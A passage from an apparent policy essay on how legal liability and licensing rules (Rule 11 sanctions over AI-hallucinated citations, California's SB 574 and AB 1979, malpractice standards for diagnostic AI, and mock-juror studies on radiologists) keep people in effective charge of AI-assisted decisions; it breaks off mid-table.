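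The judge ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. His response invoked the scribes of Ashurbanipal's ancient libraries and presented a quotation from a law firm's web page as if it came from a real case. In August, two weeks before the hearing, he submitted another brief that cited another nonexistent case.

Under oath, Feldman said he had found cases through Google and then had AI programs review his first brief in three rounds. He admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used the standard legal databases at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time. The judge disbelieved much of this account. She held that even if all of it were true, he would have broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read.

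On 5 February 2026 the judge entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost the case without a ruling on its defence. The court will set the damages later. She had considered lighter sanctions, but Feldman had kept filing false citations after every warning. She also wrote that she does not oppose using AI for legal research and writing.

The heaviest penalty fell on the client because the law binds a party to what its lawyer does. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, says that Affable's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice. How much Affable could recover would depend on Feldman's assets and insurance.

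On 9 October 2026, the judge ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for the work of exposing the false citations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The request was for $43,086.59, but the judge cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practises alone and has limited means. Courts may reduce a sanction to fit what a lawyer can pay, which is a small instance of the judgment-proof problem. Lawyers with little money may also find it hardest to check citations; Feldman had dropped a research subscription because of its cost.

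Fee awards give other lawyers a reason to look for fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that the largest payments now result from opposing lawyers asking to be reimbursed for contesting AI-tainted filings. In one Illinois case, a law firm and a partner had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the false citations. Shavell's worry that nobody will sue matters less here because a legal brief, unlike most AI output, goes straight to an opponent who wants to find mistakes in it and may get paid for doing so.

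The lawyer responsible for checking a filing can also fail to do so. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her district's court for two years. She warned that local lawyers who join a case alongside lawyers from elsewhere risk "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel".

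### How many cases there are, and what they cost

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of such incidents in a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a false citation. It also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

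The count has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put it at 129 cases around May 2025. It had reached 712 by about the end of that year, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law that summarised the Bloomberg article. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. It listed 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that downloaded and analysed the database.

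These totals suggest that the number of new cases per month has levelled off. The database gained 743 cases between about New Year and mid-May and 729 in the nearly five months after that, or around 150 to 165 a month in both periods. In April, Charlotin told NPR that the rate was still increasing, as reported in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*. The levelling off may also reflect how the cases are collected, because he relies partly on other people to send them to him, and he told Bloomberg that keeping the database up was starting to feel like too much. The rate is still high in any case, as Vaquill found 207 American entries involving lawyers for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October.

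Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that free and cheap models probably make things up in legal work at least as often as they used to. Better software may therefore not fully explain any future drop in false citations reaching the courts.

Most of the penalties are modest. Of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill found that 116 (about one in five) record a professional sanction. Sums of money appear in 158 entries, with a median of $3,000, though they include both fines and payments to opponents. The largest, in an Oregon case, is just over $110,000.

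Judges also punish lawyers for how they respond when someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the lawyers denied using AI and blamed typographical errors. Another appeals court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor measure of how seriously courts take the failure to check.

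A $3,000 penalty alone may be too small to make a busy lawyer check citations. If checking 60 citations takes two hours, the time is worth $1,150 at $575 an hour, the rate Judge Failla accepted in the fee award. If the penalty were the only risk, checking would save the lawyer money only if skipping it carried more than a 38% chance of being penalized. Most lawyers also risk suspension, public embarrassment and the loss of clients, which probably deter them more than the fine does.

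A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge the client for the two hours of checking, but one who works for a fixed price earns nothing extra for them. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist whom NPR interviewed, expects AI to push firms away from hourly billing and towards charging for each item of work. Lawyers would then feel more pressure to accept the software's first draft. A firm that reads every case would have to compete on price with firms that don't.

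### What the count can't show

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed, so the database can't show an error rate. If the use of AI grew faster than the number of recorded cases, lawyers could be getting more careful even as the total rose.

Vaquill counts 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) are for people who represented themselves. Rule 11 applies to these people in federal court, but they have no law licence to lose, and many could not pay a large fine. Their mistakes are therefore weak evidence about whether professional liability makes lawyers check their work.

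Failing to check a citation is also different from delegating a judgment. A lawyer might let AI choose the legal argument and decide what to concede, then read every case it cites. She would not appear in Charlotin's database, even though the AI made the main decisions. Another lawyer might make those decisions herself but appear in the database because she trusted a program to format her citations. The cases are good evidence that some lawyers fail to check AI even when their names are on the filing, but weak evidence about who decides how to argue a case.

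### California's rule for lawyers

California legislated on both problems in Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes it as the first American state law aimed specifically at how lawyers and arbitrators use generative AI. A spokesperson for the bill's sponsor told Bloomberg Law that both chambers passed it unanimously.

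Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), no court filing may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified", even if a person found the citation. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel, commenting on an earlier version in *California's SB 574*, points out that a lawyer could break the rule even if the filing were accurate, and warns that the rule could raise the cost of legal services. In Cooter's terms, the rule imposes a sanction, not a price. Feldman's three rounds of AI review would presumably not count as personal verification.

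Legislators softened the rule before they passed it. The earlier wording, which followed a 2025 California appeal decision, required "the" responsible attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* reports that the final text requires only that "an" attorney has verified it. One lawyer on a team can therefore check citations for the others and may not have to read the whole case, although *Park v. Kim* would require that in a federal court in New York. Under California's sanctions procedure, a lawyer generally has 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged filing, even if the judge raised the challenge. A lawyer who skips the check can wait to see whether anyone notices, though the State Bar, which licenses California's lawyers, may still investigate.

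Only one sentence in the law deals with judgment: "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The law defines generative AI but not "delegate" or "the practice of law."

In *California SB 574*, Fraser (2026), a tax and estates lawyer, shows how broadly the sentence could apply. In 1922 a California court quoted with approval a definition of practising law that included giving legal advice and preparing contracts. If preparing a contract is practising law, then a lawyer who has AI draft one may have delegated the practice of law, and the sentence has no exception for drafts she later reviews. Yet paralegals routinely write first drafts for lawyers, and lawyers have long used software that fills in templates. Fraser warns that the ban could threaten the sale of AI tools for legal research and drafting in the most populous state. He also asks whether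 the legislature may make such a rule, since the state's courts regulate its lawyers.

The rest of the law points to a narrower meaning. The law's next paragraph sets duties for lawyers who use generative AI "to assist in the practice of law", including a duty to correct the AI's errors. Those duties would have little purpose if lawyers were not allowed to draft anything with AI. An earlier version referred to lawyers who use AI "to practice law", and legislators changed that wording in the same amendment that added the ban, so they evidently wanted to allow assistance and forbid something beyond it.

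WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) describes the line between assistance and delegation as unresolved. The State Bar's 2026 guidance is more concrete, stating that lawyers must not use AI agents to make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer.

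Suppose a tenant asks a lawyer whether to accept a landlord's settlement offer. The lawyer gives the file to an AI system, which drafts a letter advising the tenant to accept. She reads the letter for three minutes, agrees with it and sends it. On Fraser's broad reading, she has broken the law because AI prepared the advice. Under the State Bar's guidance, whether she has broken it depends on whether three minutes of reading is meaningful review. A lenient court might find that she delegated nothing, because she sent the letter in her own name and will answer for it. The same wording could therefore ban all delegation, ban only sole reliance on AI, or restate the responsibility she already had.

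Even a clear definition would be hard to enforce. Opponents and judges read the document that contains an invented case, but the evidence of how a lawyer reached her advice is in her own files. She may be able to keep it confidential, because the law is unsettled on how far legal privilege covers AI-generated material. The new section also sets no penalty of its own for delegating.

Lawyers must at least tell the court when they have used generative AI on a document they submit. Patrice expects these labels to become useless as AI spreads through ordinary office software, because lawyers would have to put one on everything.

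### Arbitrators and "any part" of a decision

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private decision-maker settle it, and courts normally enforce the decision, called an award. An arbitrator mainly provides judgment. American courts generally shield arbitrators, like judges, from claims for damages. Liability therefore gives arbitrators little reason to check an AI system's work, which strengthens the case for banning them from delegating their decisions to it.

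SB 574 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. An arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. The bill's sponsor said arbitrators' decisions should be "made by people, not algorithms".

The January version of the bill went further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of it, *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), lists one clause against letting AI replace an arbitrator's independent analysis and another against delegating any task that could influence a decision. Legislators removed both, along with a clause that made the arbitrator responsible for every aspect of an award, whatever help AI had given. The final law keeps the ban on delegating but does not expressly assign responsibility.

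The missing clauses leave the meaning of "any part" open to argument. An arbitrator with 3,000 pages of invoices and letters might ask AI for a chronology. If it omits an important letter, she may never learn of the letter, and her award could be different as a result. The January text would have covered this task because it could influence her decision. The removal of that text suggests that legislators meant to tolerate such help, but a losing party can still argue that sorting the evidence is part of deciding.

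Losing parties will have good reason to make that argument. Mayer Brown warns that an award with signs of improper delegation may now face a challenge based on the statute. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court already set aside an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated decision-making authority to AI. Mayer Brown had discussed that judgment by May 2026, months before California passed its law.

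Annulment protects the principle that a person must decide, but it is a blunt way to discipline an arbitrator, because the winning party loses its award and may have to pay for a second arbitration despite doing nothing wrong. Affable likewise lost its case because of what its lawyer did. Arbitrators may still want to avoid the embarrassment of an annulment, since parties are unlikely to choose someone whose awards have been annulled.

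### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In September 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration services, and its international division (together AAA-ICDR) announced an AI arbitrator. Mayer Brown calls it the first service from a major arbitration institution to generate awards rather than only assist the people deciding. It handles construction disputes between two parties who both consent and submit only documents. Cases that depend on a witness's credibility are not eligible.

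AAA-ICDR trained the system on the reasoning in its past construction cases, with input from human arbitrators. The system first summarises each side's submissions and invites the parties to comment on the summaries. It then makes a preliminary decision and drafts an award. Under rules in force since 18 February 2026, a human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed, finalises it and signs.

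So a named person has formal authority over every award, but whether she has effective authority depends on how she reviews. She sees the machine's answer before forming her own, while in the experiments on deciding first, the opposite order reduced over-reliance. The parties' comments are a useful safeguard because the parties know the facts and have a strong motive to correct errors. But they comment on the summaries, before the draft award sets out its reasoning.

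When an AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews it, much of the saving must come from the hours she no longer has to work. Suppose she charges $500 an hour and needs 20 hours to read a file and write an award herself. That costs $10,000, which makes little sense in a dispute over $15,000. If she spends four hours reviewing an AI draft instead, her part costs $2,000, and a small builder who could not afford arbitration before may now get a decision. Most of that saving disappears if she reads the whole file first, so a provider competing on price has a reason to keep the review short.

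The best argument for allowing AI arbitration here is that both parties have agreed to it. A company that knowingly accepts a cheaper, faster decision about a late delivery of concrete loses nothing that the law obviously needs to protect. Consent would mean less if businesses put AI arbitration into standard contracts with employees or consumers, who rarely negotiate the terms. The current service does not cover such cases.

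It is unclear whether SB 574 permits the service in California. WilmerHale notes that the law does not specify whether meaningful human review is enough to make earlier AI involvement acceptable. A preliminary decision looks like part of the decision-making process under the law's plain wording, and the ban has no exception for cases where the parties consent. The association could reply that the parties themselves gave that task to AI, so the human arbitrator did not delegate it.

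Federal law may limit the ban too. The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that interfere with arbitration agreements. The Senate committee saw no conflict in January, because the bill only regulated how arbitrators use AI. That reasoning is less convincing if a court uses the California law to block an AI-led process that both parties chose. Two building companies that want an AI-drafted award can also probably get one by naming another state in their contract as the arbitration's seat, or legal home. The new section belongs to California's arbitration statute, and Mayer Brown directs its advice on it to arbitrations seated in California.

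## Medical malpractice: the doctor who answers for the diagnosis

Medicine is a harder test than legal practice of whether liability keeps decisions with people, because a diagnosis is harder to check than a citation. A radiologist who doubts an AI system's reading of a brain scan can often do little more than look at the scan again, and the patient may already have been harmed by the time anyone learns who was right. Liability may even encourage doctors to defer to the AI, because a doctor who rejects its answer and turns out to be wrong may have to defend that choice in court.

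### How the law judges a doctor

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A patient who sues for it must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury, so a bad outcome alone is not enough. American courts define that standard as what an average, competent doctor in the same field would have done in similar circumstances, and they usually rely on expert witnesses to establish it.

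*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by the law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau, describes how new technology changes that answer. In most trades, following custom has long been a weak defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held that a tugboat sailing the Atlantic in 1928 should have carried a working radio to receive storm warnings, although this was hardly a general custom at the time. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. In a later case he tested for negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Shavell's definition of proper care uses the same comparison.

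Courts were more lenient with doctors. They accepted medical custom as a defence, and under the "locality rule" they compared a doctor only with others in the same or a similar community. Both protections have weakened. Specialists now generally face a national standard, and by 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by what was reasonable instead of by what most doctors did.

The standard can change quickly once a technology proves useful. In 1910 a Washington court heard that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and it declined to treat the lack of one as clear negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim. The standard can also include a technology that later proves less useful than expected. Early studies of electronic fetal monitoring suggested that it would halve deaths during labour, and malpractice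 verdicts continued even after later studies undermined that prediction.

### From a better machine to fewer doctors

Froomkin and colleagues imagine an AI system that diagnoses some condition significantly more accurately than doctors do. They mostly have in mind radiology and pathology, where a specialist interprets images or samples for the doctor treating the patient.

They argue that once the evidence for the AI is clear, courts will find a hospital negligent for not using it, because the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents. They expect this to happen faster than it did with scanners, because a hospital can send its images to a computer elsewhere instead of buying a large machine. In states where courts still give weight to customary practice, hospitals will face this pressure later, when most of the specialty has adopted the AI.

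At this stage the law still requires a doctor. People and AI make different mistakes, so a doctor using AI may do better than either alone. If so, the standard of care is a doctor and AI working together. Once the AI alone does as well as the pair, a doctor's review costs money and prevents no harm, so the comparison that justified using AI in the hospital no longer justifies keeping the doctor.

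It becomes risky for a doctor to disagree with the AI. Suppose the AI gets 95 diagnoses in 100 right and the average radiologist gets 90. If a radiologist overrules the AI and is wrong, the patient's lawyer will tell the jury that she rejected the more accurate opinion. If she defers and the AI is wrong, she can reply that she followed the standard of care, unless the AI's answer was so absurd that any doctor should have noticed. Both mistakes may hurt the patient equally, but wrongly overruling the AI puts her at much greater legal risk. Froomkin and colleagues call overruling the machine "a terrible malpractice risk" and expect insurers to be reluctant to allow it.

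In the earlier examples, liability sometimes failed to make a reviewer check. Here the problem goes further, because liability gives the radiologist a reason to suppress her own view even if she formed it after checking carefully. She keeps formal authority over the diagnosis but has less and less reason to use it.

At first, a hospital's costs rise because it pays for the AI as well as for all its doctors. The median American radiologist earned about $400,000 in 2015, so the obvious way to recover the money is to employ fewer of them. Suppose four radiologists each read 50 scans in an eight-hour day, which gives them almost ten minutes a scan. If the hospital keeps one of them to review the AI's reading of all 200, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She may catch a ridiculous error but will probably miss a subtle one, and she remains as liable as before. Froomkin and colleagues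 say this would make her what Elish calls a "crumple zone". They expect that eventually the doctors will rebel, the cost of insuring them will use up much of the savings, or the AI will become so reliable that hospitals and insurers remove the doctors altogether.

The first step has good precedents, but it assumes that someone has shown the AI to be better than doctors in real clinics, which is difficult. The last step doesn't need malpractice law. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI is cheap enough, cost alone could lead hospitals to replace doctors.

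### Writing the doctor into the standard

Froomkin and colleagues want to keep doctors involved in diagnosis even if AI is more accurate, mainly to protect future patients. AI systems learn largely from cases that doctors have diagnosed. If AI makes nearly all the diagnoses, later systems will learn from the decisions of earlier ones, and there may be no contrary cases to reveal a consistent mistake. Fewer doctors will also train in the specialty, so fewer people will be able to notice mistakes.

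Liability gives a hospital no reason to count this benefit, because a patient cannot sue over a better treatment that nobody discovered. If the benefit were large enough, human review would be worth its cost even with the improved AI of the earlier example, but no one knows whether it is. The benefit depends on how often doctors correct the machine, which they do less often as the machine improves.

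Froomkin and colleagues reject several ways of keeping doctors involved. Bringing back the locality rule, or declaring that failing to use AI is never malpractice, would remove a reason to adopt a better tool and leave the pressure to cut costs in place. They give more consideration to a narrow exception under which a doctor who overrules the AI is liable only for gross negligence, while a doctor who fails to consult it, or fails to overrule it when she should, remains liable as before. This would make doctors freer to disagree with the AI, but the paper's authors expect that they would overrule it too often and harm patients it had diagnosed correctly.

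They prefer to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor, which a legislature or a court could do. A hospital that used AI alone would fall below the standard, however accurate the AI became. A doctor who overruled the AI would not automatically be at fault, but she would have to show that her decision was appropriate on the facts. They admit that this standard would be expensive, that some patients might be unable to afford the care, and that it would probably not last forever.

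This is a sole-reliance ban that patients enforce by suing for damages. As with other such bans, it is hard to define a sufficient review, and Froomkin and colleagues would leave that to the courts case by case. The need to prove causation is a more serious problem. A patient whom the AI misdiagnosed would have to show that a meaningful review would probably have caught the error. With the improved AI of the earlier example, few patients could show this, so a hospital would save more by skipping the review than it expected to pay in damages. The remedy therefore weakens as the AI improves, which is when its supporters need it most. Licensing law, which California's AB 1979 uses, does not require proof that the missing doctor would have made a difference.

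### Berz's reply

Amelie Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, disputes the first step of the argument. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), she argues that a doctor is not negligent merely for rejecting a machine that is more accurate on average. She writes about English law, which defers more to the medical profession. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the doctor's conduct as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can reject a practice that the whole profession follows.

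Berz's main objection is that negligence concerns a particular doctor and patient, and an average may not describe either of them. An AI system that beats the average radiologist may not beat the specialist who is reading the scan. It may also do worse in her hospital than it did in testing. Berz cites research in which hospital prediction models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. An overall improvement can also hide worse results for some patients. Suppose an AI system reduces missed diagnoses from 50 to 30 in every 1,000 patients but raises them from five to ten among the 100 who have an unusual form of the disease. A duty to always follow the system would lower the risk for most patients but double it for those 100.

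She would recognise a duty to use AI only when a regulator has approved the tool, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors can find out what data its developers used and where it performs badly. NICE evaluates treatments for England's health service, and courts already use its guidelines as evidence of good practice. A doctor would have to follow a particular recommendation only if it also came with an explanation that made clinical sense. Once these conditions were met, the doctor would have a legal duty to use the tool or give a reason for not doing so. The doctor could say that the patient fell outside the group the tool was designed for, but general unease would not be enough.

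The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Berz also expects a duty to use AI to arise eventually. She adds that wide professional use could in time replace formal endorsement. But she would have a public body judge the evidence in advance to decide when the duty starts, whereas American patients can ask a jury to judge it after an injury. Advance review protects doctors from having to defer to a tool based on its maker's statistics. Once NICE has endorsed a tool, however, a doctor who follows it within its limits is probably safe and one who departs from it must explain herself, so doctors again have an incentive to defer, this time with official backing.

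Berz's demand for explanations is harder to justify on safety grounds. She accepts that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because they can rely on the drugs to have met clear standards. An AI system that had passed equally demanding trials would seem to deserve similar trust, even if nobody could explain a single output. The research on automation bias also found that explanations can increase over-reliance. Explanations make more sense as a way to preserve the doctor's effective authority, since doctors will find it difficult to disagree sensibly with a bare number.

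How soon any of this matters depends on the task. Berz cites a 2025 study in which AI beat expert examiners at detecting ovarian cancer on ultrasound, and another in which groups combining people and AI diagnosed written cases more accurately than either did alone. In breast screening, AI alone has been less sensitive than a single radiologist, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). For many tasks, then, even Froomkin and colleagues would expect the law to require both a person and AI.

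### How mock jurors judged radiologists

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested whether people blame a doctor more for disagreeing with AI. In their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 participants judged a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and another 682 judged one against a radiologist who had missed lung cancer. According to Xi and Shroff's (2025) summary, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, each participant read one of five versions of a case and then answered whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

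The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. In the brain-bleed case, 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 72.9% did when AI had flagged the bleed. When AI had also missed it, 50.0% did, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. The radiologist was therefore judged more harshly when AI had caught the bleed, but got little protection when AI had missed it too. The cancer case followed the same pattern, with 78.7% siding with the patient when AI had found the cancer, compared with about 64% or 65% when AI was absent or had also missed it.

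Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they learned about the AI's errors. Some learned that 1% of the scans the AI cleared were in fact abnormal. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, this information reduced support for the patient from 50.0% to 34.0%, presumably because the bleed now seemed very hard to see. Others learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, which also reduced blame. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect".

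Even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 9% of those with a positive result have it. A radiologist who doubted a typical positive result from this test would usually be right, but a jury sees only a case in which the patient did have cancer.

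The team's second experiment tested whether a radiologist could reduce this penalty by changing how she works. It appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the main figures. All 282 participants read about the brain bleed, and this time AI always flagged it. The radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient received the blood thinner t-PA, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it without AI and then again with the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

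Of the 142 participants who read the first version, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read the second. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0002).

| What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved (2025) | 56.3% |
| AI also missed it (2025) | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often it does so (2025) | 34.0% |
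| AI flagged it (2025) | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it, one reading (2026) | 74.7% |
| AI flagged it, readings before and after (2026) | 52.9% |

When the radiologist read the scan twice, the result returned to roughly where it was without AI. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, or simply for looking twice. The experiment didn't separate these explanations, but a version in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result would have done so.

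### Deference or an independent first reading

If real juries behave like this, the legally safest policy for a radiologist is to report whatever the AI flags. Suppose it flags 1,000 scans that she believes are normal, and 20 of them contain a bleed. If she trusts her own judgment after one reading, and all 20 patients sue and go to trial, she can expect to lose about 15 cases. If she defers every time, she loses none. But the 980 patients without a bleed may then undergo more tests, and some of those having a stroke may not get a drug they need.

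Deferring could be the right medical choice if catching 20 bleeds is worth more than sparing the other 980 patients an unnecessary scan. But liability leads her to consider mainly the 20, since few people sue over such a scan. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, describes her position in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Her caution then causes patients anxiety and discomfort, he says, and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

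Based on the second experiment, she has another option. If she reads each scan before seeing the AI's result, records her opinion and then looks again, she can expect to lose about 11 of the 20 cases instead of 15. This would encourage doctors to decide first, which reduced over-reliance in the experiments on automation bias. Deciding first may also help patients. A 2023 review of research on lung scans, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, found that radiologists who consulted AI only after their own reading detected about two percentage points more of the abnormalities than those who used it from the start.

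They also took longer. Using AI from the start saved time, and the reviewers thought this much more feasible in a busy clinic. Whether lower liability would pay for the extra time depends on how often errors lead to lawsuits. Suppose a first reading adds two minutes to each of 5,000 scans a year. At $200 an hour, roughly what a $400,000 salary implies, this costs about $33,000 a year. If the first reading cuts the chance of losing a $1 million case by 22 percentage points, it saves about $220,000 per trial. On these figures, which are invented but not unreasonable, the first reading pays for itself only if the radiologist faces such a trial at least once every six or seven years.

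The hospital pays for those minutes, but much of the saving may go to the radiologist's insurer. The insurer could fix this by charging lower premiums where doctors record an opinion before seeing the AI's result. It could easily check the time stamps, but a radiologist could still enter "normal" after only a glance.

A cheaper arrangement is to have AI replace one of the two human readers where the rules already require two, as several countries' cancer-screening programmes do. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested this on photographs of the eye, with an arbitrator settling disagreements. The arrangement substantially reduced the human work and performed about as well in some settings. Every image still gets one independent human opinion, but a hospital under pressure to save more would naturally ask whether it needs the remaining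 human reader.

### From the vignette to the clinic

Mock trials like these are weak evidence about real ones. The participants read a short description and answered one question. Real jurors hear experts for both sides explain what a competent radiologist would have seen, then deliberate together. They must also consider whether the mistake caused the injury. An expert who explained false alarms might remove much of the penalty for disagreeing with AI.

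The experiments also did not test how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed the patient, because in every version the radiologist missed something. Earlier mock-juror experiments by Tobia and colleagues found potential jurors "surprisingly favorable" to the use of AI in precision medicine, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. That suggests deferring to AI is fairly safe, but those experiments concerned a different kind of decision.

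Court records are a poor substitute for mock trials. As Penn State notes, most malpractice claims settle privately, and those that reach court take years, so public judgments will contain little about the AI that doctors use today. Brian Sheppard, a law professor on Bernstein's team, suggests that hospitals could use mock trial results when deciding whether to settle a case or buy an AI product. If lawyers on both sides expect a jury to punish a doctor for ignoring an alarm, the patient can demand a larger settlement, whether or not a jury would have done so.

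Radiologists' own reports suggest that they do not defer to AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, covered 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI system for detecting bleeding in the brain. Half said they trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Fewer than one in five thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, so the radiologists had presumably become used to overruling it.

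The survey was small, though, and it measured trust rather than behavior. A radiologist who distrusts an alarm can still recommend another scan because she is afraid to be the doctor who ignored it. A 2026 review, *Radiologist burnout*, cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named a possible lawsuit as a source of stress. It adds that some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find them.

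A hospital might prefer not to keep such records. Berz argues that courts should be able to draw an adverse inference when a party fails to preserve information it controlled, so that a hospital could not improve its defence by deleting the AI's output. This would help injured patients prove their cases, including those whose doctor wrongly deferred to the AI. It would also lead hospitals to keep a record of every alarm a radiologist overrules.

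These surveys show that radiologists worry about lawsuits and distrust at least one AI tool, but not whether the worry changes how they use its output. A better test would follow the same radiologists before and after their hospital began to store the AI's findings. If they overruled fewer alarms afterwards, with the same software and similar patients, fear of liability would be the likely reason.

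## Professional licensing: barring AI from clinical work

A malpractice suit requires an injury, but a licensing board can act against someone who treats patients without a licence even if all of them recover. Licensing could therefore keep a doctor in charge even after AI has become as accurate as doctors.

### The two functions of a licence

A medical licence reserves certain work for the people who hold one. In California, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) states that AI may not do so, which means it may not diagnose or treat patients. This is a delegation ban, although it also excludes unlicensed people.

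A licence also makes its holder answerable to a board that can suspend her or end her career, a loss that insurance cannot undo. If the licence lets a doctor earn $150,000 a year more than she could in other work, and she is 20 years from retirement, losing it would cost her about $3 million. The threat of losing it can therefore deter her even if insurance has removed most of her fear of a lawsuit, as long as the board is likely to find out what she did.

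Neither function determines how much of a decision the doctor must make herself. The Medical Board says that California's doctors may use AI as a tool, and that they don't have to see a patient in person or in real time if the standard of care allows it. A patient could fill in a questionnaire in the morning, AI could draft a treatment plan from it, and a doctor could approve the plan from home that evening. She would have formal authority over the plan, but her licence alone wouldn't ensure that she had effective authority.

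### What AB 1979 requires

California addressed this in Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. State Assembly member Mia Bonta wrote it, and the California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored it. The law applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices.

Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), they may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed person. They also may not use it to direct unlicensed staff in such work. Without this second prohibition, a clinic could have AI tell a receptionist through a headset how to change a patient's insulin dose, with no licensed person making the decision.

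When AI informs a patient's care, the law also requires the hospital or practice to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Reminders, routine messages and paperwork that involve no professional judgment are exempt, and trainees may use AI under supervision.

The ban on independent performance covers only work that another law reserves for licensed people. If legislators later allowed unlicensed staff to do a task, AI could do it too, without an amendment to AB 1979.

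The duty to preserve judgment has a larger gap, because the law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many orders a doctor may approve at once. Suppose a hospital shows a doctor 60 treatment orders drafted by AI, with a button that approves them all. She can open and change any order, so she retains the ability to use her judgment. The AI has arguably not acted independently, because nothing happens until she clicks. But if the hospital allows ten minutes for the task, she has ten seconds per order. A board could still argue that a hospital with such a schedule has not taken reasonable steps.

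Readers can easily take the law to require more than it does. For example, Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a duty to ensure that the provider "exercises" independent judgment. A doctor who approves everything without reading it is not exercising her judgment, though she may still be able to.

### How the drafts changed

Earlier drafts demanded more.

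| Version of AB 1979 | Main rule on AI and clinical judgment |
|---|---|
| 19 March 2026 | No AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment |
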